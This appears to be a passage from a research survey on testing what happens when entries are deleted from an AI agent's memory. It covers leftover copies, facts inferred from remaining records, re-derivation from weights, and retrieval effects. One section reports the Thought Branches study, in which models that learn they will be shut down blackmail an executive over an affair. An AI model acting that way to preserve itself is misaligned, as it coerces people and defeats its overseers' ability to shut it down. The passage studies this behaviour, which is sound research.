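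Ohrimenko tested a system that gave the model at most five relevant earlier messages per reply and deleted all recorded descendants of a deleted entry. Accuracy on deleted personal facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1% of a model without memory, while accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%. On questions about fictional authors, accuracy fell from 95% to 27.5%. A model without memory scored 32.5% on these questions, so the remaining correct answers were apparently guesses rather than a sign of incomplete deletion.

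### Copies with no recorded source

A missing link can hide a whole branch of descendants. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected objects remained available after the deletion. Removing 5% left 61.8% available. Links are missing when tools read the memory store without going through the tracking code, or when an entry dates from before the tracking began.

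Other copies never had a link to the deleted entry. The office manager may complain about Orlo again in a separate message, which is recorded as an independent source. An employee may read the assistant's warning of 12 May and write "not Orlo again, please" a week later. No software recorded that the information passed through a person.

Experimenters can search for these copies by meaning, but it is hard to choose a similarity threshold for deletion. Ohrimenko tried five thresholds on 20 sets of personal facts. At a threshold of 0.2, the model still answered 9% of the questions about deleted facts, and its accuracy on the other facts had dropped from 100% to 86%. To match the deletion achieved with recorded links, she had to lower the threshold to 0.1, which reduced accuracy on the other facts to 25.8%. A threshold that suited one dataset also did not carry over to another. It is safer to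 have a person check the search results than to delete them automatically.

After the deletion, the experimenter can ask the agent directly what it knows about Orlo's deliveries. A blank answer is evidence that the deletion worked only if the agent could have answered before. Xie and colleagues therefore asked the same questions of an agent that had the same conversation without the request to forget. With one combination of memory system and model, that agent answered only 22% of them correctly, so most of the apparent forgetting would have been a failure to store the facts.

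## Facts that can still be inferred from the remaining entries

Suppose the experimenter has deleted the complaint about Orlo, everything the system wrote from it, and every separate message that repeats it. No entry now states that Orlo was late, but the assistant may still work it out from ordinary business records. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this. They placed 456 invented secrets in long conversations, deleted the messages that stated them, and tested whether a model could infer them from what was left. When given all the relevant remaining messages, the model recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets.

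### Sufficient sets and cuts

In the Orlo example, the store might still contain four entries about the April order:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | "Orlo will deliver our April paper by the 9th" |
| Calendar note | "9 April: Orlo paper due" |
| Message of 13 April | "No printer paper until Orlo's delivery gets here" |
| Courier slip | "Orlo's paper arrived on 14 April" |

The confirmation and the calendar note each give the due date. The message and the courier slip each show that the paper had not arrived by then. Either of the first two entries combined with either of the last two implies that Orlo was late, so the assistant could infer it from any of four pairs. Each pair is a sufficient set, meaning a group of entries that together imply the fact but no longer do if any one is removed.

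Let D be the entries that state the fact outright, which Zhang and colleagues call its disclosure, and let 𝒮 be the collection of all its sufficient sets. A deletion X removes the fact from the store when

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮

X must include every entry that states the fact and at least one entry from every sufficient set. A group of entries that meets the second requirement is a cut, known in mathematics as a hitting set.

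The smallest cut for the April order has two entries and is easy to find by hand. Deleting one entry is not enough, because each entry belongs to only two of the four pairs. Of the six ways to delete two entries, two work. Deleting the confirmation and the calendar note removes every due date, and deleting the message and the courier slip removes every arrival record. The other four ways each leave one due date and one arrival record, which still imply that Orlo was late.

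Some of these cuts are better for an experiment than others. If the experimenter deletes the message and the courier slip, the store still contains an order due on 9 April but no record that it arrived. The assistant might then avoid Orlo because the order seems never to have come, which is a new and worse reason. Deleting the confirmation and the calendar note instead leaves a record of an ordinary delivery on 14 April. A fact often has several smallest cuts, and an experimenter can run more than one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates such multiple cuts with facts about family members. If different cuts change the assistant's behaviour in the same way, the change is less likely to be a side effect of one of them.

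### How the benchmark works

Zhang and colleagues designed fifteen conversations, each covering one to three months of work, family and social life in an average of 2,893 turns. They decided which turns would state each secret, which would support it without stating it, and which would only look relevant. GPT-6 phrased the turns as dialogue, and the researchers checked every one. On average, a secret has 8.1 supporting turns, which are spread over eight sessions and form 15.7 sufficient sets. The smallest cut for a secret averages three turns and never exceeds five. About 27 other turns per secret resemble the supporting turns but don't support the secret.

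There are four kinds of secrets, in nearly equal numbers. Some require joining details about one person or company, as when a code name, a site visit and an address identify a takeover target. Some require adding up values, such as payments that amount to a debt. Some depend on the order of events, such as an offer, a revision and a withdrawal. The rest are relation chains, which link records about different people and companies.

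To test for a secret, the researchers asked a question with four possible answers and allowed the model to decline. The wrong answers differed from the right one in a single detail, and the model had to answer correctly with the options in two different orders. When the researchers checked the questions with Qwen3.8-Flash, it recovered 96 to 99% of the secrets given all the evidence for them. It recovered none from the single most helpful evidence turn, and none from the question alone, so guessing can't explain the results. It also recovered none from a conversation without the disclosure or the listed evidence. This suggests that the list of evidence is close to complete, though a stronger model might infer secrets from clues that this one missed.

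The main experiment used four models and five memory designs. Two keep the conversation word for word and retrieve either single turns or whole sessions. MemoryBank adds daily summaries to the raw turns, Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation as narratives, and LightMem keeps consolidated summaries without the raw text. When the researchers deleted a turn, they also deleted every entry the system had written from it, so a leftover summary of the disclosure can't explain why a secret survived.

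### Recovery with and without the retriever

After each deletion, Zhang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model could still recover the secret. Native recovery is the share of secrets the model recovers from the entries the system's own retriever selects, which measures what the agent can find in normal use. Residual recovery is the share it recovers when the researchers bypass the retriever and give it every surviving entry that comes from the evidence or the disclosure. This measures what can still be inferred from the stored entries.

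They compared three deletions. The mildest removed only the disclosure. The other two also removed ten more turns, either those the retriever ranked highest for the user's request to forget or ten that the model chose from the retriever's top twenty. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the store that retrieves single turns, the results were:

| Deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery | Share of residual recovery hidden from the retriever |
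|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100.0% | 5% |
| Disclosure | 59.9% | 98.2% | 39% |
| Disclosure and ten top-ranked turns | 22.6% | 60.1% | 62% |
| Disclosure and ten turns chosen by the model | 10.3% | 44.3% | 77% |

The last column is the gap between the two recovery rates as a share of residual recovery:

hidden share = (residual − native) / residual

Across all twenty combinations of model and memory design, deleting the disclosure lowered native recovery by 12 to 50 points, while residual recovery stayed at 85 to 99%. After the model chose ten further deletions, residual recovery was still 39 to 76%. The hidden share was then higher than before any deletion in all twenty combinations, and above one half in fourteen. A likely reason is that the cleanup and the later question both use the same retriever. Evidence that the retriever ranks low tends to remain after the cleanup, and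 is then missing from the model's input when someone asks about the secret.

Residual recovery also depends on how well the model reasons. In the single-turn store, deleting the disclosure alone lowered residual recovery of sums and other combined values by 4 to 13 points, although all the separate values were still there. The disclosure had stated the result, so without it the model had to do the arithmetic and sometimes got it wrong. Although a right answer shows that the store still supports the fact, the model may give a wrong answer only because it failed to work the fact out.

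### Why ten more deletions were not enough

Ten deletions could have removed all the evidence for any secret, since none has more than ten evidence turns. Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure. The model may have needed more deletions because it spent many on irrelevant turns, it may have passed over evidence it saw, or the retriever may never have proposed the evidence as a candidate. To tell these apart, they varied the number of candidates and deletions on 144 of the secrets. For DeepSeek and the single-turn store, they report:

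| Candidates | Deletions | Deleted turns that were not evidence | Residual recovery |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 51% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 40% |

Deleting all twenty candidates barely helped, so the number of deletions was not the main problem, and the model had not missed much useful evidence among the twenty. Offering sixty candidates reduced residual recovery by twelve points with no extra deletions. The bottleneck was therefore candidate coverage, the share of the evidence that the retriever proposed. Twenty candidates contained only about half of the evidence, because many irrelevant turns resembled the request more closely than the evidence did.

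Near misses were common. With sixty candidates, the model's deletions hit 92 to 93% of a secret's sufficient sets on average, both in the single-turn store and in LightMem. Between 31% and 40% of the secrets remained recoverable, because one intact set is enough. Over all 132 settings that the researchers tried, residual recovery closely followed k, the average number of evidence turns deleted per secret:

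residual recovery ≈ 13 × (8.2 − k) percent

By this formula, recovery reaches zero only when nearly all the evidence is gone, although the smallest cut averages three turns. An experimenter who knows the sufficient sets can delete three turns instead of eight, which disturbs the rest of the store much less.

Relation chains were the hardest to cut, even though they had the smallest minimum cuts, at 2.7 turns on average. Excluding the store that retrieves whole sessions, 72% of chains were still recoverable after the model-guided deletion, compared with 24% of combined values. In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that the firm their company hired belongs to the chief financial officer's wife. The secret depends on four links: the company hired Arden Advisory, Nina Shah owns Arden, Nina is married to Ravi Shah, and Ravi is the chief financial officer. Each link has two supporting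 turns, and deleting both turns for any one link is a cut.

These turns contain the right names but little of the request's wording. One is a booking for a wedding anniversary, and another is a company filing. The retriever ranked the seven evidence turns between 3rd and 141st, behind entries such as a reservation at the Arden Hotel. Its top twenty included only two of them, from different links, so the model deleted both without breaking either link. The top thirty also included a note that Ravi had hired Arden. Deleting it would have broken a link, but the note looks like a routine record, and the model kept it. The model deleted both turns about the marriage only when it was given fifty candidates.

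Each of the seven turns mentions Ravi, Nina or Arden, so a search for those names might have found them all. Zhang and colleagues suggest such a search but have not tested it for choosing what to delete.

### Finding the sufficient sets in an ordinary store

An experimenter studying a working agent has no list of evidence and has to construct one. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, had the same problem with facts in a model's weights. Erasing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings achieves little if the model still knows that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The researchers start from one person in the target fact and repeatedly ask the model about related people until a path of facts reaches the other person. A language model then judges whether each path supports the target, and an algorithm selects the minimum-cost group of facts that breaks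 all the paths.

The same steps would work in a memory store, where the experimenter can follow names and dates from one entry to the next. As in the memory benchmark, the search is the weak point. When Wang and colleagues relied only on what two models wrote in their answers, they found a valid path for 76% and 91% of the target facts. Adding names decoded from the models' internal activity raised this to 93% and 96%. With one erasure method and Gemma 4, erasing every supporting fact changed the model's answers to 80% of questions about nearby facts that did not support the target, while a small cut changed 16%. The cut also weakened the supporting paths less, but that trade-off matters less for text because a deleted entry is gone.

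Database researchers have measured how many extra deletions it takes to stop others from inferring an erased value. Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, erased random values from five databases. For each erased value, their method had to delete an average of 0.3 more in a collection of tweets and about 18 more in a benchmark of commercial orders. These counts assume a complete list of the rules that connect one value to another. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, point out that such a guarantee covers only the rules someone has listed. In their example, a company deletes an employee's salary band, but anyone who knows the pay scale can still infer it from the employee's job level. Deleting the level as well is not enough, because the employee's manager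 supervises only certain levels.

A cut may likewise miss sufficient sets that the experimenter doesn't know about. The experimenter can check for these by giving the model every remaining entry that mentions Orlo or the April order and asking whether the delivery was late. If the model answers correctly and explains its answer from the entries, the explanation may reveal the missed set.

### What a null or positive result can mean

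If the assistant still avoids Orlo after the experimenter deletes the complaint and its copies, it may have inferred the delay from the dates in the remaining entries. To find out, the experimenter can also delete enough of those entries to block the inference and see whether the assistant avoids Orlo less. For a sham edit, the experimenter could delete the confirmation and the calendar note for an order from Tarn, the rival supplier.

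High residual recovery alone can't show that the assistant made the inference, because Zhang and colleagues asked questions that pointed directly at each secret. An assistant buying paper has no reason to compare a due date with a courier slip.

If the assistant instead starts ordering from Orlo after the first deletion, the information may still be recoverable from its store. In the benchmark's store that retrieves whole sessions, deleting the disclosure lowered DeepSeek's native recovery from 62.5% to 24.3%, but residual recovery was still 98.7%. For relation chains, again excluding that store, native recovery fell from 81% to 18% on average, while residual recovery fell by about two points. An experimenter who looked only at the agent's answers would see a large effect and might report that the agent had lost the facts, even though its store still supported nearly all of them.

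The positive result still shows that behaviour depended on the deleted entries, but a differently worded task might cause the retriever to return the remaining records and restore the old behaviour. The experimenter can check this by putting those records in the assistant's input and repeating the order for paper. If the assistant avoids Orlo again, the information was available but the retriever had not returned it. However, choosing the relevant records for the assistant is already a hint, so it might not have made the connection by itself.

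Whether to delete the dates depends on what the experimenter wants to know. In their 2025 work on databases, Chakraborty and colleagues require only that nobody can infer more about an erased value than they could before it entered the database. By that standard, any order and delivery records stored before the complaint can stay. This standard is right for an experimenter who wants to know what difference the complaint made. An experimenter who wants to know whether the assistant depends on knowing that Orlo was late has to delete a cut, however old the records are. The choice would matter for many of the benchmark's secrets, because most of the evidence comes before the disclosure.

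### How often ordinary records imply a deleted fact

Zhang and colleagues wrote the evidence so that every secret would follow from it. Their figure of 39 to 76% therefore applies to facts with a complete and redundant trail, and they leave the question of how common such trails are to studies of deployed agents. The overall figure also depends on the mix of secrets, because the same cleanup would leave more behind in a store with more relation chains and less in one with more sums.

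*MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a lower rate. The researchers invented personal profiles of twenty facts each and deleted half of the facts. A model that saw the text of the remaining facts recovered 55 of 300 deleted ones (18.3%), but it recovered none without that text. When the researchers directly questioned memory systems that had deleted the facts, fewer than 1% of the answers revealed one. A model could also recover 36 of the 300 facts from stored images that belonged to other facts, including 17 that could not be recovered from the remaining text. If an agent keeps images, the deletion therefore has to include them too.

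Evidence can also build up without anyone planning it. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026), simulated users with 24 personal attributes, such as income and citizenship, talked to an assistant over many sessions. In one condition, a filter rejected any user message that stated or confirmed an attribute. Over ten sessions in the middle of the run, the model still newly inferred 68 of every 1,000 attributes from the assistant's notes. Kaneko and colleagues did not test deletion, and some of these inferences may have been guesses based on what is common in the population. The users were also simulated, so nobody yet knows how often a real agent's store contains enough other entries to infer a fact that an experimenter wants to remove.

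## Deleted information restored by weights, reasoning or fresh observation

Even if the experimenter deletes every copy of the complaint about Orlo, and enough order records that nobody could infer the delay from the memory store, the assistant may still avoid Orlo. Its weights may contain the fact, or just a habit that leads to the same choice. It may also reach the same decision by reasoning from the task alone, or open the courier's website and see the delivery dates again. Deleting more entries can't prevent this re-derivation, so the experimenter has to measure it or block it.

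### Tasks that the weights may already cover

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents depend on their stored experience. One of the agents, ExpeL, receives records of earlier successful runs and short pieces of general advice with each task. The researchers emptied, scrambled or replaced these entries and ran the agent again. Damaging the records lowered success substantially on most tasks, but not on questions about general knowledge. With the model Qwen3-32B and 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, the agent answered this many correctly:

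| Entries | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Musique |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intact | 62 | 48 |
| Records of earlier runs altered | 63–65 | 43–47 |
| General advice altered | 63–65 | 44–47 |

The losses on Musique are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the model's pretrained knowledge is enough to answer these questions, so the stored experience adds little.

That is plausible, but the weights may not be the only source of the answers. In the researchers' sample prompts, the agent answers such questions by searching Wikipedia, so it could have looked up many of the facts. The entries also described how to handle other questions and did not contain the answers. Running the agent without entries or search would show how much it can answer from its weights alone.

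The weights can also supply the right action without the fact. If the model tends to pick the cheapest supplier and Tarn is the cheapest, the assistant avoids Orlo whether or not it knows about the late deliveries. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*. An agent must predict whether two projects are ready and whether a third, which needs both, can go ahead. Its store records the status of only the first project. The best possible agent would use that entry to lower its expected loss from 3/8 to 1/4. An agent that falls back on a fixed plan whenever any fact is missing has a loss of 3/8 with or without the entry. Deleting the entry would give a null result for this second agent, although a better agent could have used it.

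### The no-memory baseline

Lin and colleagues measured the no-memory baseline, the score with an empty store, for two models on three benchmarks. In another condition, both models received the same short ledger of the past conversations and the same passages retrieved from them.

| Benchmark | Model | No memory | Ledger and passages | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LoCoMo | DeepSeek Flash | 0.167 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
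| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.225 | 0.590 | 0.365 |
| LongMemEval-S | DeepSeek Flash | 0.080 | 0.598 | 0.518 |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.098 | 0.642 | 0.544 |
| PersonaMem | DeepSeek Flash | 0.457 | 0.596 | 0.139 |
| PersonaMem | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.365 | 0.598 | 0.233 |

PersonaMem asks multiple-choice questions about a user's changing preferences, and a model can often pick a sensible option without knowing the user. With memory, the two models scored almost the same, but GPT-4.1-mini gained much more because it did worse without memory. The measured value of a store, v(M) − v(∅), therefore depends on the model as well as the store's text. A high baseline also leaves little room for any entry to help. If the assistant avoids Orlo in 95% of runs with an empty store, a note against Orlo can raise that rate by at most five percentage points.

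*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* applies the baseline to single entries. Its method, Causal Memory Intervention, runs the model on each task without memory, with one candidate entry, and with an altered version of that entry. From the three scores it computes

utility = score with the entry − score without memory

stability = score with the entry − score with the altered entry

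and keeps an entry if its utility is above zero and its stability is not negative. Entries that supported the right answer had an average utility of 0.307, compared with −0.009 for irrelevant ones and −0.033 for misleading ones.

This utility is v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of adding entry i to an empty input. The leave-one-out effect, v(M) − v(M ∖ {i}), is the effect of removing the entry from a full store. Measuring both can help explain why a deletion had no effect. If the store contains two copies of the Orlo note, removing one has no effect, but adding one to an empty input still does. If the weights already lead the assistant away from Orlo, both effects are close to zero. An entry that helps only alongside another can also have zero utility by itself, so finding no effect on either measure doesn't prove that the weights are responsible.

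The altered entries are less informative. Useful entries had an average stability of only 0.027, so the altered versions still raised the score by about 0.28, presumably because the alterations left most of the useful information in place. The experimenter would have to change a particular fact to find out whether the model relied on it.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the baseline agent, which had no memory, scored 0.429 but succeeded on only 3.4% of tasks. The scoring gives partial credit, even for keeping to a word limit, so 0.429 does not mean that the weights contained 43% of the answers. A pass-or-fail score is easier to interpret as a measure of what the weights supply. The paper's method also needs a known right answer and several extra model calls per entry, and it was tested on only 87 tasks. The system could read labels marking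 which entries were harmful, and ordinary memory stores don't have such labels.

### How often models answer from their weights

Models can answer many questions without any supplied text, including some written to require a long search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave six models four attempts, without tools, at each question in four difficult benchmarks. On average, they answered 38.9% of the questions correctly at least once. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave the exact answer to 36.65% of 3,869 questions without any retrieved text, and Qwen3-32B did so for 18.58%. These are the relevant figures for deletion, which leaves nothing in the input to contradict the weights.

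Other studies supply a false statement and check whether the model repeats it or gives the answer from its weights. This is closer to overwriting a note than to deleting one. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gave 31 models false statements, such as the wrong capital for a country, and then asked them about the same facts. On average, the models gave the answer from their weights 24% of the time. The share was 58% for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company founders. Larger models used their weights more often.

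A low share of answers from the weights can mean that the model followed the text or that it never knew the answer. To distinguish these, Fouilhé and colleagues asked the same questions without the false statement. Several of the smaller models then named none of the book authors correctly, so their low shares were partly due to not knowing the answers. The wording of the question also affected the share, by 95 percentage points in one model.

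Newer models usually follow a false statement in the prompt if nothing else there competes with it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, and to 7.6% and 6.1% when the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found more resistance to false statements, even when GPT-5.2 was told to rely only on a passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. The statements in *Three Regimes* were single sentences about such things as film directors, and most were not absurd. The rate at which a model answers from its weights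 therefore isn't fixed, so an experimenter can't subtract a standard figure from a result.

An agent does not always use what its weights contain. *LiveBrowseComp* also tested models with a search tool after removing every document that supported the right answer. The models answered an average of 26.1% of these questions with no tools, but 6.2% with this search tool. Jeripity Venkata cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that an irrelevant passage made models abandon an answer learned in training in more than 60% of cases.

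In a deletion experiment, the score can therefore fall below the no-memory baseline. After the Orlo note is gone, the assistant may read several unhelpful entries about other suppliers and make a worse choice than it would have with no notes. The measured effect then includes both the loss of the information and the harm from the remaining entries, so it overstates what the note contributed.

### A removed thought often comes back

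A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it acts. If an experimenter removes a sentence from this chain and lets the model continue, the model may write the same thing a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) introduces a way to measure this.

The researchers used a test in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that it will be wiped at five o'clock and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. They cut each chain before every sentence in turn and let the model continue 100 times from each cut. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

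Let S_i be the original sentence at position i and T_i the sentence that the model writes there instead. Let A be the outcome when the original sentence stays and A′ the outcome after resampling. The simpler measure is

importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". In words, importance is the change in the distribution of outcomes when a sentence with a different meaning takes the original's place. The change is a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

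D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

which sums over the possible outcomes a. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

This measure ignores the rest of the chain of thought, where the removed idea may return. The researchers therefore defined a stricter one, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

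It compares outcomes in the same way, but uses only continuations in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence repeats the original's meaning.

To find such continuations, the researchers resampled repeatedly. Each time, they searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one they had removed. If it was close enough, they cut the text there and resampled again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds that its idea survives.

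Controlling for reappearance changed which sentences appeared to cause the blackmail. The simpler measure, which removed a sentence only once, gave all types of sentences similar importance because the model could write a removed plan again. By the stricter measure, sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening the executive by email, mattered considerably more than others. Statements about the assistant's own survival stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds of removal, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003.

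The stricter measure has its own weakness, because it selects continuations by what the model wrote later, and these may be unusual in other ways. A model that happens to decide on a polite appeal has no reason to mention a threat again, so the plan's absence may result from the new decision rather than cause it. This problem matters most for plans, because a run that never mentions blackmail can hardly end in it. The low importance of survival statements is harder to explain this way. However, Macar and colleagues caution that the models' internal processing may not match what the models write.

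### How far this applies to stored notes

An experimenter can make the same comparison after deleting a note. In an invented example, the assistant avoids Orlo in 90 of 100 runs with the note and 85 of 100 without it. In 70 of the runs without the note, the assistant's reasoning still mentions that Orlo is unreliable, and it avoids Orlo in 68 of them. In the other 30, it avoids Orlo only 17 times, or 57%. The note seems to raise avoidance by five percentage points if the experimenter counts every run, and by 33 if they count only the 30 deleted-note runs without that mention. The larger figure has the selection problem described above. It would be safer to find out where the idea came from, block that source in all runs, and repeat the experiment.

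Stored memories are most like reasoning text when they contain plans or general advice. A model can rewrite a deleted sentence about blackmail because the emails that prompted it are still in the input, but a stored note often outlasts the conversation it came from. Once the store contains no evidence about the April delivery, reasoning alone can't recover the date the paper arrived. Reasoning can easily recover a note such as "Check a supplier's record before ordering", though, since a capable model might think of that anyway. This may be one reason altering general advice had so little effect in the study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, though they also found that much of the advice was vague and had little influence on the model's output.

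Reasoning text can also carry deleted information without stating it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the first part of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. If an experimenter deletes the Orlo note halfway through a run, the reasoning already written may still lead the assistant away from Orlo. The test should therefore start in a new session, with no reasoning saved from before the deletion.

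### Looking the information up again

Agents can often replace a deleted fact by repeating the action that first revealed it. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, measured this in two coding agents. They deleted reasoning, tool output or whole steps from the record that each agent carries through a task, rather than from a long-term store. They collected 9,400 runs across 42 ways of deleting and 100 programming tasks.

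When the software waited two steps before deleting anything, 37 of 42 comparisons showed no significant loss in the number of tasks solved. The agents compensated by reading files again. Deleting tool output raised the share of file reads that were repeats to as much as 7.5 times its normal level, and runs became longer in 21 of the 42 comparisons. An experimenter who recorded only whether the agent solved the task would see a null result and miss the extra work.

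Deleting content immediately was more harmful, with significant losses in 19 of 42 comparisons. The agent never saw the deleted output, and if it read the file again, the software could delete that output too. The two-step delay gave the agent time to act on the content or repeat it in its reasoning. The same deletion can therefore give a null or positive result, depending on whether the agent has already used the information and whether it can get it back.

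The software also left these agents a short note wherever it had deleted something, which may have prompted them to look for the missing content. An agent with an edited memory store would have no such reminder, so an office assistant whose Orlo note was deleted may look up the delivery dates less often.

An agent can also relearn a skill during the test if it has enough time. Almost all the agents in *Is this machine playing?* discovered rock-shattering within thirty hours, but one-hour runs were apparently too short for agent 2 to rediscover the technique after the researchers erased its notes on it.

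If looking something up takes time, the effect of deleting a memory depends on how much time the agent has. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an archive of four records, one of which holds the answer. A note gives the address of that record but no information about the answer. With the note, the agent needs one lookup. Without it, the agent needs 2.5 on average and never more than four, so deleting the note doesn't affect accuracy if the agent can make four lookups. If it can make only one, deleting the note raises its error rate from zero to 3/8.

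An agent that finds a deleted fact again may save it back to memory. For example, the assistant might check the courier's website and write "Orlo delivered late in April", so the deleted note is back when its next run begins. If the experimenter reuses the same memory store across runs, the edited agent becomes more like the intact one with every run, and the measured effect of the deletion shrinks.

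### Controls and their costs

Two versions of the no-memory baseline help to separate the possible sources:

| Condition | What can supply the information |
|---|---|
| Entry deleted, other entries kept | Other entries, lookups, weights |
| Empty store, lookups allowed | Lookups, weights |
| Empty store, lookups blocked | Weights |

The model can reason in all three. Suppose, in another invented case, that the assistant avoids Orlo in 88%, 85% and 30% of runs respectively. The large drop in the last row suggests it has been looking up the delivery dates. The baselines require two extra sets of runs, but the experimenter can reuse them for every entry tested on the same tasks. Blocking lookups is harder because an assistant needs some tools to place an order, so it is better to hide the relevant records than to remove the tools.

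Another control is to exclude facts that the model can already recall without the memory. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) first asked each model 830 questions without any evidence, and kept a question for that model only if it gave a wrong answer. The study left these screening runs out of its results to avoid counting the same wrong answers twice. One attempt is a weak screen, because a model that answers a question correctly half the time will often pass. Asking several times in different words is stricter. Sun and colleagues counted something as a model's belief only if the model gave the same answer to several versions of a question and rejected the alternative. That rule is deliberately cautious about what counts as a belief, so it can miss facts that the model recalls only some of the time. An experimenter who wants to exclude known facts should therefore drop a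 fact after even one correct answer, although this leaves a smaller and harder set of questions.

*Think Big, Search Small* used a less knowledgeable model, Qwen3-32B rather than DeepSeek, to write the final answers, so that a right answer was more likely to come from the retrieved text. This method is simple, but the results may not apply to the stronger model that a developer wants to use.

The experimenter can limit relearning by keeping runs short and making the store read-only. Both restrictions have to apply to the intact agent too, because an agent that normally saves its progress may do worse when it can't. Short runs also make some notes look more important than they would be in normal use, as in the archive example, so reporting results for more than one time limit helps.

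*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) shows how to begin the comparison mid-task. The researchers stopped each run just after the software had replaced the agent's context, then continued copies of the run with the agent's saved notes intact, with blank notes, or with notes from another task. Every copy had the same task state and remaining budget. Blank notes lowered average success by 14.1 points, and notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. The agents could still recover information by working on the task, so these figures measure the loss that remained after any recovery.

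The experimenter can also check whether the deleted content came back. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues counted a file read as a repeat if at least 80% of its distinct lines had appeared in an earlier read. For the Orlo note, the experimenter could search the logs for visits to delivery records, compare the assistant's reasoning with the deleted text, and inspect anything it saved. These checks take little effort if the logs already exist, but they can miss paraphrases, and they can't detect a fact that the model used from its weights without writing it down.

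### Why invented facts give cleaner results

The surest way to prevent a model from recovering deleted information from its weights is to use information that did not exist when the model was trained, such as a random code or an invented supplier. The information should also lead to an action that the model would not take by default, since otherwise the model could take the same action without the information.

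Real but recent facts are an alternative. *LiveBrowseComp* used 335 questions that depended on little-known events from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. Such questions take a lot of work to write and check, and they become less useful as the answers enter newer models' training data.

When the facts are invented, a correct answer almost has to come from the supplied text, so deleting that text has a large and clear effect. The effect may be smaller for familiar knowledge, which the model's weights can also supply. For example, a coding agent may need a note to know a customer's invented project code, but not to know that it should run the tests before submitting a change. An experiment with only invented facts would overestimate how much the agent depends on a note about running tests.

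Agents also work differently on familiar topics. *LiveBrowseComp* found that in ordinary search tasks, more than half of the models' queries began with an idea from the model's own reasoning instead of a retrieved document. A stored note may therefore serve mainly to confirm what the model already suspects. Deleting it could make the agent keep searching or abandon a correct answer, and an experiment with invented facts would not reveal this. On recent questions, search scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on familiar ones and the models ranked differently, although people needed about the same effort for both sets.

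Invented facts are a good substitute for details that a model's weights can't contain, however capable the model is, such as the date of a small firm's paper delivery. They are a poor substitute for general techniques and well-known facts, which the weights may already contain. An experimenter who tests both kinds of note should report the results separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many of each the test included.

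### Whether such a null result is an error

If the assistant avoids Orlo just as often after the deletion because it checks the courier's website, it does not need the note to avoid Orlo. That null result is correct for a developer deciding what to keep. The note may still be worth keeping if it saves time, so the developer should compare the number of steps and the cost as well as the final choice.

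The result is also correct, and important, when the question is whether deleting a note will stop unsafe behaviour. If an agent's weights lead it to leak private information without the note, deleting the note will not make the agent safe. But we can't infer that the note never caused a leak, because the agent may have relied on it in the original run and used its weights only after the deletion, as in preemption.

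The information may still be important despite the null result. The assistant may depend entirely on knowing that Orlo was late, but be able to learn it from either the note or the courier's website. If the website goes down, or the developer switches to a model that doesn't check it, deleting the note could affect what the assistant does.

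## Removal that also changes retrieval, format and length

Leftover copies, inference and re-derivation can all hide the effect of a deletion. A deletion can also have an effect that has little to do with the deleted text, because it changes which other entries the agent sees and the format and length of its input.

### The entry that moves up

If the retriever always returns k entries and an experimenter deletes one of them, the next best match takes its place. The experiment then compares the deleted entry with its replacement rather than with no entry.

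Suppose the office assistant sees three entries (k = 3) when an employee asks for printer paper, and these are the best matches in its store:

| Rank | Entry | Similarity to the request |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | "Tarn charges $4 a ream" | 0.81 |
| 2 | "Orlo delivered late in March and April" | 0.78 |
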